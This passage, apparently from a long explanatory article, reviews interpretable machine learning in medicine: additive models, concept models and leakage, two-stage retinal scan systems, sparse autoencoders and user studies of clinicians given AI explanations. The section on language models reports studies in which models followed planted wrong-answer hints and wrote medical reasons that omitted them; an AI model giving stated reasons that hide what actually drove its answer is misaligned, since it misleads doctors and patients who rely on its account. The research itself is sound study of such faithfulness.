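She has a theoretical reason to expect such ties. When data are limited, many different models fit them about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed, and models that tie on a small dataset may perform differently with more data.

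Comparisons on tables of data mostly support her, with some limits. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tested both types of model on a total of 430 datasets. Additive models are readable models that sum one curve per input. The papers declared the neural network better for 27 percent of the datasets and the additive model better for 19 percent, and they gave no clear verdict for nearly half. When Doohan and colleagues analysed the reported scores directly, neither type was consistently better. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more inputs, though this advantage shrank over the years.

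However, most of these networks were tiny. The review's top category for complexity starts at 150 adjustable numbers, and its top category for inputs starts at 10. The model that Brusini and colleagues used for misclassified diabetes has 347 inputs, so the review provides little evidence about problems of that size.

In larger and newer comparisons, readable models rank near the top but not first. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model on 300 datasets, where it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into classes. In *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 datasets, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found that combinations of tuned neural networks did best on average, and that models trained in advance on other tables led on small datasets. One of these pretrained models has since extended its lead,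 and *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the model's strongest version is more than 200 Elo points ahead of every model from outside its family on that benchmark.

Elo is a rating borrowed from chess, and a lead of 200 points means winning about three comparisons in four. The rating reflects how often a model wins, not by how much, so the higher-rated model may make only slightly fewer errors.

In medicine, even a small gap can matter. In the study of English children, the combined model caught about 88 more of the 1,516 type 1 cases than logistic regression, a model anyone can read. A more flexible readable model might have closed part of the gap, but someone would have to try it to find out how much. But in the small Saudi study, logistic regression beat the neural network by 12 percentage points.

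Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. If the black box were 98 percent accurate and an interpretable model 97 percent, a hospital could then decide whether the extra point was worth the loss of reasons. Either rule would require developers to test interpretable models, and someone would have to pay for that work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

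Images are harder. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains there, and a curve for a single pixel would mean nothing to a doctor. A readable image model therefore has to turn the pixels into something meaningful first, such as a clinical sign or a map of tissue. (Rudin's own preference is for networks that compare parts of an image with learned typical examples.)

### Additive models

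An additive model for a patient's record calculates

z = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

and converts z to a probability in the same way as the diabetes network. Each x is an input, b is a constant, and each g is a curve that training fits to the data. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line. Here the curve for BMI might fall steeply between 22 and 30 and then flatten, and a doctor can look at the plot and object to it. For the man of 38, an invented model of this kind might give:

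| Input | Contribution to z |
|---|---|
| Constant | −1.5 |
| Age 38 | +0.6 |
| BMI 22 | +1.1 |
| HbA1c | +0.2 |
| Recent weight loss | +1.2 |
| Total | 1.6 |

A total of 1.6 gives a probability of 0.83. These five numbers are the whole calculation, whereas SHAP would have to average over many orderings of the inputs to produce similar-looking bars for a neural network. If the doctor knows that steroids have raised the man's blood sugar, the doctor can remove the contribution from HbA1c, which leaves a total of 1.4 and lowers the probability only slightly, to 0.80.

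The best-known medical result comes from the pneumonia data with the misleading asthma pattern. Caruana told Microsoft Research that his team's additive model was as accurate as the neural network he had refused to use, and that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability was gone "for certain kinds of problems". Statisticians invented additive models in the 1980s but kept their curves smooth and simple. His team gained accuracy by letting the curves bend more.

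An additive model with one curve per input can't represent an effect that depends on a combination of inputs. The simplified network with two features, young age and low C-peptide, gave a score of 0.90 to a patient with both. An additive model that matches the network's other three scores has to give that patient 0.79. Developers can fix this by adding a term for the pair, g₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a doctor can view as a coloured surface.

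Dimitriadis and colleagues included every pair of inputs in their model because single curves did not do as well, but 347 inputs form 60,031 pairs, and no doctor will look at that many surfaces. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that common methods also produce surfaces too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. He restricted each surface to a simple bell shape. On six datasets, his model was about as accurate as standard additive models and came close to those with unrestricted pairs. Additive models still lose accuracy when an outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

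A readable curve can also mislead. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different ways of fitting additive models can produce contradictory curves with equal accuracy. If HbA1c and average glucose rise and fall together, one model may attribute the whole effect to HbA1c and another to glucose. Each curve accurately shows how its own model calculates, but a doctor who sees only one could take it for a fact about diabetes. The Rashomon set makes a simple model likely to exist but unlikely to be the only one. Chang and colleagues also found that models using only a few inputs can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly, which would be a danger for people who develop type 1 diabetes when they are over 50 and overweight.

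Curves may also bend where the training data included no patients. Dimitriadis and colleagues saw steep changes in regions without data, and they plot the number of training cases behind each curve so that readers can spot this. To see how such models perform on unfamiliar cases, they left regions of the data out of training and then tested the models on those regions. In 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading method based on decision trees. However, two datasets accounted for more than half of the average advantage, and none of the 22 concerned patients.

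### Concept models

A concept model predicts named clinical signs from an image and then uses only those predictions to reach a diagnosis:

image → scores for the signs → diagnosis

For a photograph of the retina, the signs might be microaneurysms (small bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages and hard exudates. Doctors have to label these signs in the training images, as well as the diagnosis. If an ophthalmologist sees that a haemorrhage reported by the model is a speck of dust, they can set that score to zero and rerun the second step.

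Koh and colleagues set out the modern version of the design in 2020 and tested it on knee X-rays, using signs such as bone spurs. Their model graded arthritis about as accurately as an ordinary network, and correcting its mistakes about the signs made its grades more accurate. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) cites another team's ultrasound model for appendicitis in children, which lets doctors make the same kind of correction.

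The weakness is that a score can reflect more than the finding it is named after. For example, 100 photographs might all show microaneurysms, but only 50 have a clinic's mark in the corner. Of those 50, 45 come from patients who need referral, compared with 5 of the 50 without the mark. Training might lead the first step to give microaneurysms a score of 0.9 when the mark is present and 0.8 when it is not. The screen shows "microaneurysms present" every time, which is correct. If the second step refers patients with a score above 0.85, it is right for 90 of the 100, but the doctor believes it chose whom to refer based on microaneurysms when it actually relied on the mark.

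Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines the kind in this example with an inequality:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

C is the true presence of the sign, Ĉ is the model's score for it, Y is the diagnosis, and I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. In the example, the true sign carries no information about who needs referral, because every photograph has it, but the score carries a great deal. A score can also carry information about other signs on the list. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that a model with leakage may be unsafe for clinical decisions. The usual test, whether the model identifies the signs correctly, can't detect leakage, since the model in the example identifies them perfectly.

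Developers can round each score to 0 or 1 before the second step. That removes the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, but it also discards real uncertainty about a faint haemorrhage. Another design replaces each score with a list of numbers and often matches an ordinary network's accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these lists tend to make leakage worse. These designs therefore show the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Rudin calls a myth.

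Leakage also has defenders, as the title of the 2026 paper suggests. A list of signs is rarely complete, and if the image contains useful evidence missing from the list, blocking that evidence means fewer correct diagnoses. But a separate entry labelled "other evidence in the image" would serve a doctor better than a microaneurysm score with that evidence hidden in it.

### Two-stage systems

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system from the London-based company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital that analyses three-dimensional scans of the retina with two networks. The first turns each scan into a map that assigns every point to one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, fluid or an image fault. The second receives only the map, from which it estimates the probability of each diagnosis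 and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation.

The first network learned from 877 scans on which people had outlined the tissues, usually in about three of a scan's 128 slices. The second learned from the maps of 14,884 scans and the patients' confirmed diagnoses. Some parts of a scan are ambiguous, so the system contains five versions of the first network and can show an eye specialist all five maps, which differ where the scan is unclear.

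On 997 new patients, the system made the wrong referral decision for 5.5 percent. The two best of eight human experts were wrong for 6.7 and 6.8 percent when they saw only the scan, and the other six did significantly worse than the system. The system never recommended observation for a patient who needed urgent care. De Fauw and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to go straight from scan to referral, and it had the same 5.5 percent error rate. This is good evidence for Rudin's view that image models can gain some interpretability with little loss of accuracy, although with 997 patients a difference of a percentage point could easily have gone unnoticed.

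The intermediate step may even improve performance. *iERM* describes a two-stage system that grades the severity of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of tissue that grows over the retina. The system outperformed a direct classifier on the developers' own data and on two outside datasets. With a map, developers also need to retrain only the first network when a hospital buys a different scanner, because fluid on the map means the same thing whichever machine took the scan.

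DeepMind (2018) presented the map as a way for professionals to gain insight into the system's "thinking". This is true of the first step, because an ophthalmologist can lay the map over the scan and see whether the fluid is really there. The first network was also trained on outlines, not diagnoses, so training did not reward it for encoding a hidden diagnosis in the map, as a concept model's first step may do.

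The second step is still a black box. If the map shows fluid, a damaged layer and an image fault, the ophthalmologist can't tell which of them led to "urgent". The second network could be relying on a shortcut, for example if a certain image fault were common in scans of very ill patients who couldn't keep still. It also receives no information about anything the 15 classes don't cover. Replacing it with an additive model of fluid volumes and layer thicknesses would let the ophthalmologist follow every step from the map to the decision, but might reduce accuracy.

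### Language models that write out their reasons

A language model such as ChatGPT can produce reasons without any of these designs. When asked whether the 38-year-old man has type 1 diabetes, it can write a fluent paragraph about his weight loss, BMI and age. But the way the model produces text doesn't guarantee that these points decided its answer, even though the paragraph looks like a careful colleague's reasoning.

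A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, using all the text so far to calculate how probable each possible continuation is. If it gives its diagnosis first, the reasons that follow can't have produced it. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the diagnosis because they are part of the text used to calculate it. But the model also uses the question directly, and the network's internal values may already make one diagnosis more probable before it writes anything. It was trained on a lot of text in which people justify conclusions, so it can write a plausible justification for almost any diagnosis, including a wrong one.

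Researchers test whether a model gives its real reasons by adding something to a question that should not matter, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention the addition. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a hint naming a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", to 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

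| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Reasons mentioned the hint | almost never | 51% | almost never |

A model that follows instructions might reasonably take such a hint seriously, but it is worrying that two of the three models then wrote medical reasons for the wrong answer and hardly mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned the hint more often but followed it about as often as the others. A simple text search counted the mentions and could have missed subtle ones. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

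Outside medicine, Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained to reason at length don't always disclose the hints they use. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a broader test with six kinds of hint, including an expert's supposed opinion, a claim that the model gave this answer before, and an answer key hidden among the question's technical details. It notes that when hints are more explicit, models may follow them more often and also disclose this more often. Results from one explicit hint may therefore not hold for subtler influences.

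In a clinic, the hint could be a referral letter that says "probable type 2". Suppose a language model reads the letter with the rest of the record, answers "type 2" and cites the man's age and HbA1c. A doctor who doesn't know that the letter was the deciding factor will count the model's answer as a second opinion, although it partly repeats the referring doctor's.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. Any short account leaves something out, and the points it does mention may also have influenced the answer. But this does little to reassure a doctor if the missing point is the one that changed the answer. The 2025 paper looks only at cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, where the omission matters most.

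Afolabi and colleagues also tried removing the evidence that a model cited. Each model gave up to five reasons and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The team then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10 percent of these removals changed the answer, which the researchers consider a sign that the stated reasons often weren't the real ones. This is weaker evidence than the hints provided, because a doctor who diagnoses type 1 diabetes from antibodies, ketones and weight loss would keep the diagnosis if any one of them were missing, even though all three were real reasons.

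The team also argues that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. But the models had initially answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly, and the difference was clear only for ChatGPT. The models also passed one test, since they did not start to favour position B when every worked example in the prompt had its correct answer there.

In a 2025 experiment described by Afolabi and colleagues, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". Every model became substantially less accurate, although the medical facts in the questions were the same. A model that had worked out the diagnosis and compared it with the options should still have answered correctly, so some of the original answers probably came from recognising familiar combinations of question and answer.

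Readers can't easily make up for this by judging the text. In the last part of Afolabi and colleagues' study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to 30 patients' questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the three models, while the laypeople rated them about equally well.

### Reading a network's internal features

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can try to read the values inside the network instead. An image network computes a list of numbers for each X-ray, but a single number usually means nothing to a doctor because it responds to a mixture of things, perhaps ribs, a pacemaker and a certain kind of shadow.

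A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate such mixtures. It converts the list e into a new list of features a, most of which are zero for any one image, and then rebuilds the original list from them:

a = max(0, We + b)  ê = Va + c

W, V, b and c are numbers that training adjusts. In its common form, training minimises

‖e − ê‖² + λ Σ a

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each feature may then respond to only one thing. A researcher looks at the images in which a feature is strongest and names the feature, for example "fluid around the lung".

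Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied sparse autoencoders to large general-purpose networks for medical images. At best, the resulting features reproduced 94.1 percent of the variation in the numbers the networks use to represent images. Ten features preserved up to 87.8 percent of the performance on later tasks, with 99.4 percent fewer numbers to look at. The team also checked that the features could still be used to find similar images. A language model described individual features, and the researchers could search for matching images using clinical language.

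These checks suggest that many features correspond to something a radiologist would recognise, but they don't establish that a particular diagnosis depended on a particular feature. To test that, a developer could set the "fluid around the lung" feature to zero inside the network and see whether the diagnosis changes, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays. The features' names need testing too, since a language model's description may be plausible but wrong. The performance lost by using only ten features could be on the rare subtypes that doctors most need help with.

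Other groups are trying the same method on different medical models. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) uses it to generate radiology reports, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies it to a language model that also processes images. The 2025 paper cites similar work on a network for pathology slides.

Wesp and colleagues call their method a promising pathway, but doctors can't yet use it to check one patient's diagnosis. Developers could use it sooner. If a feature turned out to respond to portable X-ray machines, they could switch that feature off and measure how much of the network's accuracy had depended on it. Where a suitable tool exists, a doctor who wants to inspect part of the actual calculation today would do better with an additive model's curves or a tissue map.

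## Do explanations make doctors more accurate?

Being able to inspect part of a model's calculation doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. A doctor might ignore the explanation, misread it, or find it so convincing that they accept a wrong diagnosis. Researchers test the effect by giving doctors cases with a known diagnosis and counting how many they get right with each kind of help.

An experiment on explanations should also test doctors who see only the model's prediction, because the prediction usually helps by itself. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with the prediction and a heat map. The heat map accounted for less than one point of the six-point gain, a difference that could be due to chance, and 31 percent of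 the changes that surgeons made because of it were incorrect.

The test also has to include cases that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients. Doctors who see only its predictions diagnose 70 of those 80 correctly and 8 of the other 20, for a total of 78. With explanations, they get 76 of the 80 right but only 4 of the 20, for a total of 80. Their accuracy has gone up, but the explanations may only have made them agree with the model more often, which a more confident tone could also have done.

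In general, if explanations raise accuracy by g where the model is right and lower it by l where it is wrong, and the model is right in a share a of cases, the overall change is

a × g − (1 − a) × l

In the example, this is 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 20, or 2 points. Any explanation that makes people agree with the model more often will look helpful if the model is right often enough. To show that explanations help doctors judge the model, an experiment has to find a gain in doctors' accuracy when the model is right without a matching loss when it is wrong.

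### Heat maps

A much larger experiment, from 2023, included both predictions without explanations and a faulty model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose real patients with respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. An AI assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a random half of the participants also saw heat maps.

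On their own, the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the same model with heat maps raised it by 4.4. The maps added 1.5 points, or 15 more correct diagnoses per 1,000.

The team had also trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high score for pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heat maps did not reduce the loss. The clinicians could have detected the age bias from the maps, which highlighted bones. Low bone density is a sign of old age, but pneumonia affects the lungs. A developer comparing many maps might have noticed the fault, as happened with the COVID networks, but the clinicians were diagnosing one patient at a time.

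Adding detail to an explanation can make doctors less accurate. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was 81 percent accurate. When clinicians saw only its suggested diagnosis, they were right about 74 percent of the time, which was better than without AI. Showing the probability of each diagnosis made no difference. When the screen also showed the tumour's estimated location, accuracy was 7.3 points lower than with the suggestion alone, and when it added confidence levels for the location, accuracy was 6.8 points lower. All the clinicians completed the conditions in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images may have caused part of the drop.

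Better heat maps might not solve the problem. Ud Din and colleagues mention an experiment with 92 radiologists in which researchers designed the explanations by hand instead of computing them. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. In another study, eye-tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

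Heat maps may also have little effect in a busy clinic. In one of the few tests during routine care, 45 emergency physicians received an AI's predictions with heat maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The AI was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

### Explanations closer to a doctor's own reasons

Explanations may work better if they resemble the reasons that doctors give each other. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists used an AI designed to give explanations of this kind. The average of their sensitivity and specificity was 79.9 percent when the AI gave no explanations and 82.7 percent when it did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Explanations improved the performance of 34 dermatologists, but worsened that of 20 and made no difference for 22.

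Individual differences were also large in an experiment with prototypes. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like one they saw at 30 weeks. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested such a network with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, who estimated the age of the fetus in 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages.

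| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Seeing the network's prediction clearly reduced the participants' errors. Adding prototypes reduced them further, but that improvement could easily be chance, and only the rise in confidence was significant. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions. However, they had not trained to estimate age by eye.

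Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often each person relied on the model appropriately, which meant relying on it when it was closer to the truth than they were and not when it was further away. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8 percent of cases with the prediction alone and 69.2 percent with prototypes, and this difference was not significant either.

Individual participants reacted in opposite ways, which these averages don't show. One agreed with the model 49 percent of the time before seeing prototypes and 98 percent afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 percent. Participants who said the explanations had helped them had generally become more accurate, and some of the others had become less accurate. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, though with ten participants they could have detected only a very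 strong predictor. For now, a hospital has no good way to decide which staff should see explanations.

### Written explanations for skin conditions

Language models can easily write a fluent explanation for any diagnosis. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how AI explanations affect lay people and doctors. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was always right about 10 of the 12. Every participant saw its prediction with a confidence figure. One group saw nothing else, while the other groups also saw a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model that could analyse images.

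The participants' accuracy was 69.7 percent without AI and 75.8 percent with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| | Prediction only | Heat map | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly persuade. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised doctors' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right in 10 of 12 cases, the net gain was 2.9 points (10/12 × 4.8 − 2/12 × 6.5). If the AI had been right less than about 58 percent of the time and doctors had reacted the same way,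 they would have been less accurate with the written explanation than with no explanation.

If doctors reacted this way to the hypothetical diabetes network, which is 98 percent accurate, written explanations would raise the doctors' accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points. The network recognises only 65 percent of people with type 1 who are over 50 and overweight, and for them the gain would be less than one point.

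The written explanations misled people partly because the language model had to justify a diagnosis that a separate image network had already made. In one case, the network mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma. The language model pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match, which sounded like good evidence because it is a recognised warning sign. The language model rarely invented signs, but it often cited ones that were faint or only partly present.

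In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the three most likely diagnoses from a photograph, without the patient's history. Their first choice was right 11.5 percent of the time without AI, and the AI's help raised this by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 with the written explanation. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the physicians had resisted its errors.

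Both results are weaker than they look. The 8.1-point difference between the bare prediction and the written explanation has a p-value of 0.268. If the two were equally helpful, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 27 times in 100. The 95 percent interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of the written explanation.

The claim of resistance has a more basic problem, because physicians who are right 11.5 percent of the time give few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Each physician saw two wrong predictions for the four main diseases, or 306 in total. If the physicians would have diagnosed 11.5 percent of these cases correctly on their own, wrong advice could have changed only about 35 correct answers, or roughly nine for each kind of help. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis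 would not have affected the figures.

Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that a larger share of students than physicians deferred to the AI. This supports the idea that experience makes people less likely to defer. But the researchers counted people as deferential if they were wrong whenever the AI was wrong, which includes people who didn't know the answer and never considered the AI's.

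The study appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that lay people gained about 13 percent when the AI was right and lost about 21 percent when it was wrong, which matches the preprint. It also repeats the conclusion that physicians' accuracy held steady under bad advice. The physician figures above come from the preprint. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". His experiments support the claim about beginners well. The experts improved with the AI, but they improved least with the written explanation.

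### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A few months earlier, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that written reasoning made doctors considerably more accurate. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, and every case included a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

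| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI's first choice | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

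Radiologists who saw the reasoning did significantly better than those without AI, and 7.2 points better than those with the short answer. The gains from the short answer and the ranked list were not significant.

Part of the advantage came from more accurate AI diagnoses. Asking a language model to reason step by step can improve its answers, and here it diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly instead of 15. If radiologists were right 90 percent of the time when the AI was right and 40 percent of the time when it was wrong, that one extra correct case would raise their accuracy by 2.5 points, about a third of the 7.2-point advantage, even if nobody read the reasoning.

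When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. In those cases, doctors were correct 94.0 percent of the time with the reasoning and 89.6 percent with the short answer. This second analysis leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most, so it doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

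The last two rows of the table give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians recognise the model's mistakes. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with the reasoning as with the short answer. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty than when it was correct, which would be odd if they had been checking it closely. It seems more likely that the reasoning made them more willing to accept good advice but did not change their response to bad advice. That would still be better than the result for Xu's lay participants, who became more likely to accept both.

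The ranked list did worst, although it resembles how doctors work through possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. A diabetes screen that shows type 1 and type 2 with their probabilities is less likely to have this effect, since doctors seldom have to think of a third type. Still, showing alternatives may not make people more critical.

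### Why the two results differ

A small benefit from written reasons, say 2 points, would be compatible with both Xu's and Spitzer's experiments, even though written reasons ranked last among the kinds of help in Xu's and first in Spitzer's. The interval for Xu's physicians includes a benefit of up to 4.4 points over the bare prediction, and the interval for Spitzer's radiologists starts at 0.3 points over the short answer.

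The two studies also made different comparisons. Xu's bare prediction was a label with a confidence figure, while Spitzer's short answer averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason. Spitzer's experiment therefore largely compared a long explanation with a short one. His language model also made the diagnosis itself, whereas Xu's wrote justifications for another network's diagnoses, whether or not they were correct.

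The doctors also differed in expertise. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' experience and were working in their own field, with the patient's history in front of them. On the cases in the matched comparison, those without AI were right 77.6 percent of the time. They knew enough to judge an explanation of a scan, whereas a family doctor who can identify one skin condition in nine from a photograph has much less knowledge to check an explanation against.

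A third experiment removes some of these differences. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, each judge an AI's findings on 80 chest X-rays. The participants saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. They believed they were using four different models, but the same network made every prediction and was right 70 percent of the time.

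Averaged over all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with the written explanation alone than with text and heat map together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with the heat map alone. These participants relied too much on the AI even though they had medical training and could partly do the task themselves. This suggests that the resistance of Xu's physicians may not carry over to easier tasks, but it doesn't contradict the result for Spitzer's radiologists, who were experts in the task.

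Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate whether each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can describe the X-ray largely accurately even when the AI's diagnosis is wrong. In those cases, participants who read the explanation were about 10 percent more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw none. A doctor can look at the X-ray and find the shadows the explanation describes, which makes it convincing even if the AI has misinterpreted them. Making explanations more accurate can therefore increase overreliance, unless explanations of wrong diagnoses become less accurate.

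The participants liked the written explanations best. On average, they also thought the model was 17 percent less accurate with heat maps than with written explanations, although the network was the same. A hospital that chose between explanations by asking its staff would probably have picked the written ones.

### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

An AI's answer can influence doctors more if they see it before forming their own view. Xu and colleagues had some participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's answer from the start and later reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. But among physicians who received written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 points higher when its answer came first. Among lay people, the difference averaged 8.4 points, which could be due to chance. The measure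 of deference is the same crude one as before, though its flaw affects both orders equally.

Based on this evidence, Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. By contrast, Spitzer and colleagues cite research finding that suggestions from diagnostic software improve accuracy if they come before physicians have formed a hypothesis, but do little afterwards. Both effects are plausible. An early prompt helps most when a doctor has not thought of type 1 diabetes, because after a week of treating the patient for type 2, the doctor may be tempted to dismiss an alert. But if the doctor would have suspected type 1 anyway, an early "no" is a greater risk, because it could lead them to drop the correct diagnosis.

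An explanation may still be useful to someone checking work they have already done. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight sleep specialists mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings, with AI help either from the start or as a check once they had finished. Checking with explained help led to results about 30 percent better than checking with black-box help, measured event by event. It also took longer, and most of the specialists preferred to have help from the start. The researchers scored the marks against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so anyone who followed the AI was likely to score well.

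### Confidence, trust and faulty reasons

Explanations raise confidence more reliably than they raise accuracy. The sonographers became more confident with prototypes but not significantly more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, 16 clinicians were more confident and found the work less demanding when they used the system, but their diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same. Confidence that rises without accuracy can be harmful, because a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order the test that would reveal the error.

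Higher confidence does no harm if it rises mainly when the doctor is right. Without AI, the confidence of Xu's physicians was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations the correlation was 0.49, and some of this benefit remained even when the AI was wrong. This is the best result for written explanations in the physicians' experiment, but the physicians usually got the task wrong, so the finding needs repeating on a task they can do.

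The effect of explanations on trust is less predictable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and their confidence. In the breast imaging experiment, more detailed explanations had no significant effect on trust. The sonographers' answers moved slightly towards distrust after they saw the prototypes, and one said that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". By the end of the study, they were less comfortable using such software in their own practice than at the start. Some may have found that the network judged images in a way they did not recognise. If so, it was reasonable to lose some trust, and a developer who treated that loss as a failure would be tempted to make the explanations more reassuring.

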